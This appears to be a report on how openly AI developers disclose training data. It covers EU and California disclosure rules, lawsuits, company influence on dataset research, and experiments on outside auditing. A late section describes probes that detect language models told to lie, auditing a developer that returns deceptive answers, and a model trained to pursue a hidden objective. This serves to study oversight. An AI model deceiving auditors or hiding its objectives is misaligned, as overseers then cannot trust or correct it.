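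The overall share has risen and the companies have overtaken the universities, even though nobody has released anything new. Coakley and colleagues similarly suggest that the company papers still appearing are essentially academic research or work that no longer gives a commercial advantage. This explanation fits the recent years better than 2018, when company participation was near its peak and company papers had already begun to improve.

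The two trends also concern different things. A university group might test Meta's Llama model on a public benchmark and put its code online. The paper would count as open on both measures, although Meta has not released Llama's training data. As more research relies on models like Llama, readers can learn less from a paper's openness about the data behind its results.

### What a datasheet offers

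A developer that can't or won't release a dataset can still document it. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who maintains it. Some of these facts can't be learned from the data itself. For example, a file of captions doesn't show what the annotators earned or which pages a filter deleted.

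Documentation and access therefore work best together, as they did in Šuppa and colleagues' audit of FineWeb2. Without access, readers have a datasheet whose writers can report only the problems they looked for, and must trust them about the rest. CommonPool's makers warned of sensitive information in general terms, but auditors who could see the images found the credit cards.

Many developers don't publish even a basic description of their models. Hugging Face encourages people who upload a model to add a model card, a document that describes it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which only 44.2 percent of the models on the site had one.

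### The European Union's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The requirement took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

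Providers fill in a six-page template from the Commission's AI Office. They list their data sources under headings such as public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, and describe how they respected copyright restrictions and removed illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that they must summarise the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, and that this requirement is lighter for small companies. C4 drew on about 15 million websites, so the list for a similar dataset would have about 1.5 million entries and leave out the 13.5 million sites with the least content.

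According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help parties such as copyright holders use their rights under EU law. But someone checking training data for slurs or telephone numbers needs the data itself, which the law does not require anyone to publish.

Providers can be vague even about the size of a dataset. For text, they can tick a box for under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range is 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, would go in the same box as a dataset ten times larger.

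Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively for summaries and had found only five by 12 January 2026, none from the major providers. They assess each summary with 242 metrics and combine the results into two grades: transparency (whether the document is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). Two of the three researchers belong to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count.

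The threat of enforcement seems to have helped. The lab had found 39 summaries by early August, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 and gives grades for 64 of them, including these:

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
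| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus v1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Only 15 of the 64 summaries got a B or better for transparency, and most of those came from small companies, public bodies and open-model projects. The companies with the most money and staff could easily have filled in six pages well, so they probably got low grades because they chose not to disclose more.

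The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. Google made 14 of them, though a summary for a whole family of models may cover some of these. IBM made four, and the lab found no summary for any IBM model. IBM, which came first for voluntary disclosure in 2025, may therefore be breaking a disclosure law. But the lab may have missed IBM's summaries, since it says many summaries are extremely hard to find. The AI Office is investigating compliance and can impose fines.

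A provider sometimes discloses more about one model than about a similar one. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies one description of the data to the model and all its later releases, so readers may not be able to tell whether a later version was trained on new data.

### Checking a real summary

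Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discloses that the company used private datasets of text and images from third parties. It describes those that are not publicly known only as "covering diverse domains and content types". It names ClaudeBot as the company's own web crawler. AI Accountability Lab's assessment, *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Common Crawl is the only dataset Anthropic describes individually, and that Anthropic adequately identifies its crawlers but not the content they collected.

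An outsider who tried to check these statements would not get far:

| Question | Can an outsider check? |
| --- | --- |
| Did ClaudeBot visit my website? | Yes, if the site keeps a log of its visitors |
| Which other websites did it copy? | No |
| Was a page in Common Crawl available to Anthropic? | Yes, if the provider states which archives it used, and most providers don't |
| Did that page survive the filters? | No |
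| Who supplied the private datasets? | No |
| Does the data contain private telephone numbers or abuse images? | No |

The most useful item in the summary is the crawler's name, ClaudeBot, because website owners can use it to request that their sites not be crawled in future. The name doesn't show whether the dataset already contains an earlier copy.

Other summaries have similar gaps. AI Accountability Lab found that, as of August, no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled, even though the template calls for them. xAI's summary for Grok described no measures to remove child sexual abuse material, so an outsider can't tell whether xAI took none or did not mention them.

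The summary for Apertus v1.5, a model from a Swiss public research project, gives only slightly more facts but is much easier to check. Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports 17 trillion tokens from public datasets in more than 1,000 languages, and describes the training data as fully transparent and reproducible. An auditor can therefore inspect the data to see whether the filters worked. When a company keeps its training data private, the lab can grade only a document that outsiders can't compare with the dataset.

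### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013 has required a similar public summary since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released in 2022 or later that people in California can use, including free ones. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, how the developer cleaned it, and when it was collected. Developers may give size ranges or estimates for datasets that keep changing.

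The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair business practices, and neither side yet knows how much detail a court would demand. In its disclosure, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad types, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and says collection began in about 2018. An illustrator can't tell from this whether a model learned from a particular drawing.

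*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that policymakers want training-data disclosures to work like nutrition labels. A food inspector can check a nutrition label by testing the food, but the public can't get a copy of the dataset behind GPT-6 and has to trust what the developer says about it.

xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, has sued to block even this modest requirement, arguing that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. xAI says even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

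In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than political speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the law remains in force. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November.

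Several AI researchers and two nonprofit groups have asked the appeals court to uphold the law. They argue that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its data, as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes legal experts' concern that a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger transparency requirements unrelated to training data.

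### Lawsuits as a way in

A copyright lawsuit can force a company to show outsiders the data itself. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, which in a case about training often includes the dataset. In the authors' case against OpenAI, both sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection.

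This is deeper access than any disclosure law provides, but very few people get it. Those who do must usually keep what they see confidential, so a researcher hired as an expert can't publish an audit afterwards. They are looking for evidence that the company copied their clients' work, so they have no particular reason to count slurs or medical records.

Searching a developer's training data during a lawsuit can be slow and awkward. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data, and that the company's engineers had then erased some of their results. They did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested.

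Some of what lawyers learn about training data in lawsuits reaches the public through rulings and settlements. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* disclosed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion, and the settlement gave authors a searchable list of about 480,000 works.

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to limit voluntary disclosure, because a detailed list of sources could help others decide whether to sue. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. When AI Accountability Lab examined the EU summaries a year later, it found no mention of the data sources then at issue in AI training lawsuits.

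## Interviews, funding records and disputes over critical research

Many of the people best qualified to criticise training data work for large technology companies, used to work for them or have accepted their grants. Funding records, interviews and one famous dispute suggest that these ties affect what researchers examine and publish. This evidence does not show that the ties reduce criticism overall, and company staff wrote some of the most important early work on the faults of datasets.

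### Who gets credit for data work

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews conducted between May and July 2020 with 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis, wildlife protection and landslide detection. They worked in India (23), the United States (16), Nigeria (10), Kenya (2), Uganda (1) and Ghana (1). Just over half worked at start-ups, and the rest at large companies or universities.

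The study's title quotes one interviewee, who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that building models led to publications, prestige and jobs, while data work was slow and hard to measure, and it was hard to persuade clients to pay for it. Their university courses had used tidy practice datasets and taught them little about collecting or cleaning data.

The researchers were looking for "data cascades", in which a fault in the data causes trouble much later. For example, an eye-disease model trained on clean images failed in use when there were specks of dust on the images. About 92 percent of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 17 of the 53 described one that came from conflicting rewards. A health worker in India, who earned 3,000 rupees a month, told a start-up's founder that collecting good data had never raised her salary, so she had stopped trying.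 Eight of the 14 interviewees in Africa reported a cascade caused by conflicting rewards, compared with seven of the 23 in India and two of the 16 in the United States.

Large AI developers pay for data work that improves their models' scores. In these smaller projects, even that work was neglected, perhaps because some faults took two or three years to appear. Most of the interviewees did not work for large companies, so the low status of data work is not limited to the companies that dominate research. But Sambasivan and colleagues found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, and about three-quarters of the interviewees had collected data from scratch. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about web-scraped datasets or about auditing datasets made by others.

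On a panel reported in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), the statistician Bhramar Mukherjee called the complaint "persistent", although she used almost the same words as the 2021 title and may have been repeating it. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) reports interviews with people who contributed to online-safety datasets for Tattle, an Indian organisation. Tattle treated them as experts because they had lived through the problems the data described. Most were satisfied with their pay and cared more about the project's goals than the money. People who choose to join such a project are probably unlike most paid annotators, whose wages in poorer countries often fall below the legal minimum.

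### What influential papers criticise

Researchers get little credit for criticising a widely used dataset. Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS and found that the papers often pointed out the limits of earlier work to make a new method look better, but rarely criticised another paper's dataset, methods or goals outright. Birhane and colleagues argue that the field does not count a critique or repair of a harmful dataset as novel, and that the pressure to report scores on familiar datasets keeps those datasets in use. This pressure affects academics with only public funding as much as researchers at companies such as Google.

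This finding comes from close reading, with no reported count of critical papers to support it. The choice of papers also made the result likely, because a new method that thousands of people can use will normally receive more citations than a critique. Critiques published at FAccT could not be in the sample. NeurIPS opened its track for dataset papers in 2021, two years after the newest papers in the sample.

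### Company ties at four universities

The best-known figures on company money in computer science come from Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). They checked the websites and CVs of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 Big Tech companies. The companies are the same ones Birhane and colleagues used for authors, minus DeepMind. Direct funding means a grant or award at any point in a professor's career. "Any tie" also includes company funding during graduate study and any past job, internship or consultancy.

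| Professors | Number | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, share of all | Any tie, where known | Any tie, share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

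The percentages depend heavily on the professors who published too little information to classify. The share of all 267 with direct funding would be 29 percent if none of these professors had received it and 73 percent if all of them had. Professors who win grants may be more likely to publish a full CV, which would make the percentages for known cases too high.

Of the professors who had written about AI ethics, 58 percent had received direct funding, the same share as among those who worked on AI in general. These figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethics researchers for grants. The gap in the broader measure, 97 against 88 percent, is based on only 33 people, and that measure counts even a single internship 20 years earlier.

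Two later publications repeat the 84 percent figure without its qualifications. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* states that 84 percent of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. This appears to be the same figure, but it omits the restriction to four universities and known cases, and treats past jobs as current funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the result to academic computer scientists in general, although Abdalla and Abdalla warn that it does not extend beyond elite universities.

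Better disclosure would make such counts more reliable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes an article on AI policy by 17 authors, five of whom, including a vice president at Meta, did not disclose their company affiliations. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete funding history online. Their own includes an internship that one of them did at Google.

### The comparison with tobacco

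Abdalla and Abdalla compare these ties with the tobacco industry's support for science. In 1954, American cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The industry's lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and looked for projects that could link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets.

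Much of this research was sound. The industry benefited because scientists spent their time on questions that did not threaten it. Abdalla and Abdalla think funding from technology companies could have a similar effect even if nobody intends it, because researchers adjust their proposals to suit funders. They do not claim to prove that companies try to manipulate universities.

Medicine has better evidence of such effects. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite reviews of clinical trials which found that company-funded trials favoured the sponsor's product more often than other trials did. The trials were often rigorous, but companies selectively published the favourable ones. There is no comparable set of results for AI ethics, where two studies seldom test the same thing. The closest evidence is against such an effect,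 since Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers considered social impact about as much as academic papers did.

The comparison has other weaknesses, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla discuss. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and damage is harder to trace to an algorithm than a death is to cigarettes. The tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla also say they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers had dismissed the idea that funding could influence them. That reaction may have made readers pay attention, but it is not evidence for the comparison.

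Cancer researchers could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but AI researchers need a company's permission to study its private datasets. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) stresses that technology companies both control the data needed to study their products and pay for much of the research.

Company funding also has benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby in which academics with industry funding published more than their colleagues and could work on newer and more interesting topics.

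### Who pays for the conferences

Klaudia Jaźwińska, who wrote the Princeton post, looked up the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the ten organisations that sponsored the most conferences, six were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. The US National Science Foundation, which usually gave $15,000 to $25,000, was the only frequent sponsor that was not a company. A company that gave $50,000 to a 2021 conference on human-computer interaction was entitled to 34 benefits. Top sponsors' benefits typically include free places, publicity and contact details for attendees who want a job.

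In a comment below the post, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that none of this shows control. He said the conferences he had helped run paid their core costs from registration fees and used company money for extras such as student travel, so they could have survived without company money. He added that universities, companies and governments agree on most technical goals, such as making models more reliable. But he agreed that academics must act as a counterweight on questions of power and social harm, and that governments and foundations should fund that work steadily. Another commenter thought that companies sponsor conferences mainly to recruit, and that they influence research far more by hiring the people who write the papers.

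FAccT, which publishes much of the critical work on datasets, did not meet Dietterich's standard. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) gives the conference's accounts for 2022. Sponsors provided $365,000 towards costs of $786,500, and 71 percent of the sponsorship came from companies. Registration fees brought in $187,000, little more than half of the $336,500 spent on items the review describes as essential, such as the venue and streaming. (The review gives the essential total as $386,500, which seems to include $50,000 for invited speakers.) A one-off gift from the Association for Computing Machinery, the society behind the conference, would have been enough to cover the rest of the essential costs that year.

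FAccT's sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or how the conference spends their money. Its steering committee turned down Google and Meta as sponsors in 2022 but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, so the conference could not yet do without company money.

The committee's membership may matter more. Of its 72 members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, and seven of those had ties to Microsoft. Microsoft gave only $5,000 in 2022, but according to Microsoft (2022) its researchers had 17 papers accepted that year. This supports the commenter's view that hiring mattered more than sponsorship. Solon Barocas, who co-wrote the review, works at Microsoft Research, and the review describes him as "himself conflicted". The review recommends limiting each organisation to two seats.

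For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for the FAccT conference. Several worried about industry's influence, and one wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Only 60 of the 918 people emailed replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the survey does not show how common this worry is.

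Funding varies at other conferences. In *Become a sponsor*, EAAMO, a smaller conference on algorithms and access to opportunity, lists only societies, foundations, universities, governments and a few journals as funders for 2021 to 2023. One of them, Schmidt Futures, is funded by Google's former chief executive. By contrast, ACL, the main conference for language processing, says its 2026 meeting could not have taken place without its sponsors, which include Meta, Apple and Alibaba Cloud.

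### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who proposed datasheets, co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. She left after a dispute about *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she wrote with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others, some of them at Google.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviews the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use, their biases, and readers' tendency to find meaning in any fluent text. It argues that teams that gather text faster than they can describe it build up "documentation debt", meaning that their datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors recommend planning for documentation from the start and collecting no more than a team can document. They also argue that a large dataset is not necessarily varied.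 For example, OpenAI chose the web pages used to train GPT-2 from links on Reddit, where most American users were men and most were young.

Google and Gebru agree on much of what happened. A manager at Google approved the paper for submission to FAccT, but the company later told its employees who had co-written it to withdraw it or remove their names. Gebru replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google ended her employment immediately.

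Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had accepted Timnit Gebru's resignation. He said that Gebru and her co-authors had sent their paper for internal review one day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent to colleagues about its treatment of women and minorities. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of their literature review. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised that Gebru's departure had led some employees to doubt their place at the company.

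Young and colleagues say that Google "aimed to censor research critical of their own business". *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a news article that reached a similar conclusion about the limits of freedom in a corporate laboratory. Google's complaint that the paper left out research might have been fair, but reviewers usually deal with such gaps by asking for changes, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper.

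Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported on internal Google documents about research on sensitive topics. Abdalla and Abdalla cite this report as evidence that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams. The quoted phrase came from a manager's comments on a single draft about recommendation software. The consultation rule is the more important evidence because it applied to many papers.

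Gebru's case shows that a large company could try to stop its employees from publishing criticism, even after a manager had approved it. One case can't show how often this happens. It is also a poor guide to the usual outcome, because the paper was published in March 2021 and became one of the most widely read in its field. If other researchers quietly withdrew or softened a paper, outsiders would probably never know. Dean's stated objections concerned energy and bias rather than undocumented data, so the case is weaker evidence of how companies treat criticism of datasets than of how they treat criticism of large models.

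### Critics on company payrolls

Company staff have also published a great deal of criticism. Six Google researchers wrote the 2021 interview study, and the company publicised the results in a Google Research blog post, *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*. Google researchers also co-wrote the 2020 survey of dataset problems, the essay comparing datasets to infrastructure, and the study that traced half of all dataset use to twelve institutions. Gebru and most of her co-authors were at Microsoft Research when the group first proposed datasheets in 2018.

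Dietterich suggests, as one explanation, that professors rather than executives may set the research agenda at a company that hires many of them. Companies also benefit directly from better data. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* reports a less flattering view, that technology companies support ethics research to improve their public image. A paper can be correct and useful whatever the company's reason for funding it.

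Nearly all this work criticises habits across the field or faults in public datasets. None of the studies just mentioned examines a private dataset owned by the researchers' employer. *Quality at a Glance* went further, since its Google authors helped criticise their own company's mC4 dataset, but mC4 was already public.

Some researchers see academia and industry as complementary. Liang and colleagues found that in 2020 academic teams' median score for unusual combinations of citations, a measure of novelty, was 2.8 times that of industry teams. Mixed teams wrote highly cited papers at least as often as industry teams, but scored lower than academic teams on novelty. The results support funding both sectors, but they do not show which scrutinises data better, because a paper can combine unusual sources without criticising anyone.

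### Less criticism, or different criticism?

Critics use "capture" to mean that an industry gains control over the people who are supposed to examine it. For datasets, this could mean that company ties reduce the amount of criticism, change its subject or keep it from being published, and each of these effects would leave different evidence.

The claim that company ties simply reduce criticism is the least well-supported version of the argument. If it were true, criticism should have become rarer as companies took a larger part in influential research, but nearly all the best-known audits and critiques of datasets date from 2018 or later, when company participation in leading conferences was near its peak. AI research was growing quickly in those years, however, so there might have been even more criticism without the ties.

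There is better evidence that company ties change what people criticise. A 2021 FAccT paper describes an audit of software that Pymetrics sold for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid a Northeastern University team led by Christo Wilson and let it read the source code. The team agreed to test only certain criteria set by the company. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Young and colleagues object that the conference approved an audit that the audited company had helped to define. But outsiders could not have read the code without the company's help.

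Company researchers' preference for public datasets fits the same pattern, but lack of access can't explain it, because they are the people most likely to have access to private ones. Confidentiality, fear of lawsuits and pressure from managers could all explain it, and in each case readers still don't find out what is in the private data.

Unpublished criticism is the hardest to detect. Google's review rules and Gebru's case show how a company could keep criticism from being published, and fear of copyright claims gives companies a further reason to withhold unfavourable audits. The tobacco industry's documents came out decades late, but AI companies could provide evidence earlier by registering internal audits when they begin and later stating whether they had published the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Until something like this exists, outsiders can't tell from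 a lack of published criticism whether a company's staff found nothing, never looked or were not allowed to say.

### Protecting auditors

Most auditors need a company's cooperation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI systems made from several connected parts, and reports that nearly 75 percent were internal, partly because outsiders could not get access. It contrasts this with medical devices, where authorities can inspect the whole system. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools, and catalogues 390 tools. Many of these helped to evaluate a system, but fewer helped to discover harms or get them addressed.

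Several proposals would make paid audits more trustworthy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between an auditor and a company it has audited, and limits on selling that company other services. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that auditors publish how the company paid them, who reviewed their findings and whether they signed a non-disclosure agreement. A reader could then tell whether an auditor was free to report unfavourable findings.

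Auditors without a contract are freer to publish but face more legal risk. In 2016, Wilson and other researchers sued the US government. They wanted to test websites for discrimination by creating fake job-seeker profiles, and feared prosecution because this broke the sites' terms of use. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that breaking such terms is not by itself a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or block a researcher. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on its platform.

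In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre, who also leads the Data Provenance Initiative, asked AI companies to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided the researchers reported problems responsibly. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

A safe harbour of this kind would give less protection to somebody who audits an open dataset. The main legal risks come from photographers whose pictures the auditor copies, people whose personal details the auditor stores, and laws against possessing abuse images, and an AI company cannot waive any of these. European Union law lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Independent auditors have only a weaker exception, which owners can opt out of. Somebody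 like Vinay Prabhu, who was not backed by an institution when he helped to audit LAION-400M, would therefore have less protection than a professor doing the same work.

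## Experiments on what an outside auditor needs

An auditor who cannot see inside a model can sometimes compensate by querying it more. No comparable method works for an undisclosed training dataset. Outsiders can test whether a particular document was in the dataset, but in the best-controlled experiment so far, a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unused documents identified only about 4 percent of the used ones.

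### Swapping one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with different amounts of three resources. *Access* is how much of the model's internal workings the auditor can see. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another, and an ordinary user sees only the final answer. *Data* means the queries the auditor puts to the model, not its training data. *Compute* is the size of the auditor's own detection program, a small neural network called a probe.

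In one of the three tasks, the auditor had to spot lies by large language models. The models answered simple questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city, sometimes under instructions to deceive that the auditor could not see. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

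For the model Mistral Small, a probe with access to each reply and the probabilities of its words scored 0.883 after training on 3,000 replies. A probe of the same size that also had access to one internal layer scored 0.884 after training on 180. On a graph of replies against access, a line through these two points is a *level curve*, which joins combinations of resources that work equally well. For an auditor who wanted this score, access to the layer replaced about 2,800 training replies.

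The exchange rate varied a great deal between the four models, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters:

| Model | Word probabilities, 3,000 replies | One internal layer, 100 replies | One internal layer, 3,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Qwen, even 3,000 replies fell far short of making up for the missing layer. On average, the first visible layer added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor negotiating with a company could therefore ask for access to one layer and lose little by giving up the rest.

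These scores probably overstate how well the probes would work in real audits. Probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. Training on more replies often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

### Fairness and cheating

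The number of queries mattered more than seeing inside the model when an auditor had to measure its fairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers, on artificial records of people in two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' shares of yes answers, so a classifier that approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other has a gap of 0.15. With all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error in the auditor's estimate of the gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing inside the classifier reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

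Sampling error may explain this. If an auditor splits *n* queries equally between the groups and compares the answers, the standard error of the gap is at most 1/√*n*. This maximum is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100, and looking inside the model does not make the sample larger.

Access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. For this task the team trained another 1,500 small classifiers. The auditor asked about one record, and the developer sometimes returned the classifier's response to a similar record with the opposite answer. An auditor who saw only the yes or no scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a false answer looks the same as a true one.

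Access to the classifier's confidence raised the score by 0.08. Access to the last internal layer added another 0.06 and the first added 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.69, though this includes audits with a single query per classifier. Using more than about 100 queries improved the score little.

All three tasks involve examining models, not the contents of training datasets, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to training data for future work. Their results therefore bear on dataset scrutiny only indirectly. The closest parallel is between the answers in the cheating task and the summaries that disclosure laws require, because outsiders have to take both on trust.

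The results also provide little evidence about the compute divide between companies and universities, because almost any laptop could handle the largest probe, which had 200,000 parameters. Mapping the level curves took much more compute, about 3,700 GPU hours across the three tasks, because the team trained probes for hundreds of combinations of resources. The team also needed models whose true fairness gaps and lies it already knew, which a real auditor would not have.

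### The 2025 auditing game

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of auditors to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's weights (its parameters) and training data was enough to uncover the objective, while the team that could only query the model through its ordinary interface failed.

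Only a handful of teams took part, and only one had to rely on queries. That team's failure could be due to its choices or bad luck as well as its lack of access. The comparison also changes two things at once, so it cannot show how much the training data alone helped. Still, this is the only experiment described here in which auditors could read a model's training data, and it suggests that doing so may help them explain the model's behaviour.

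### Looking for traces of a document

An outsider who has the model but not its data can try *membership inference*, which tests whether a given document was in the training data. Training on a document makes a model give higher probabilities to its words. The simplest test therefore averages the log probabilities of the document's words and treats a high average as a sign of membership. The tester needs either downloadable weights or a service that reveals these probabilities.

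A high result can also mean that the document is easy to predict. A standard software licence will score well even if the model never saw that particular copy. The tester needs to estimate how the document would have scored if the model had not trained on it, either from similar documents that the developer did not use or from a *reference model* that never trained on the document.

Many early successes came from poor comparisons. A benchmark called WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that only counted words, without using the model, and identified 94.7 percent of the members while wrongly accepting 5 percent of the non-members. It did far better than the best test proposed with the benchmark. An article that mentions Covid-19 cannot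 date from before 2017, so the words alone can often reveal which group an article belongs to.

*SoK* (2024) found strong differences of this kind in all six of the datasets it examined. A newspaper that compared its articles from 2016 with its articles from 2026 could easily make the same mistake, and seem to prove that a developer had used the older ones when the model had seen neither. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can tell how well any such test works in practice without a proper sample of unused documents.

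### Fairer tests

Researchers can make fair comparisons with models whose training data is public. Wang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Its developers had shuffled the training texts, so the texts a model had seen partway through training differed only by chance from those still to come. The team took a copy of each model from partway through training and tried to tell the two groups of texts apart. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published tests scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

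*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for such failures. A model trained only once on each of billions of texts may retain little trace of any one of them. Texts in the training data also overlap with texts outside it, which makes membership unclear. For example, if a model was trained on ten websites that quote most of a news article, but not on the article's original page, it is hard to say whether the article was in the training data.

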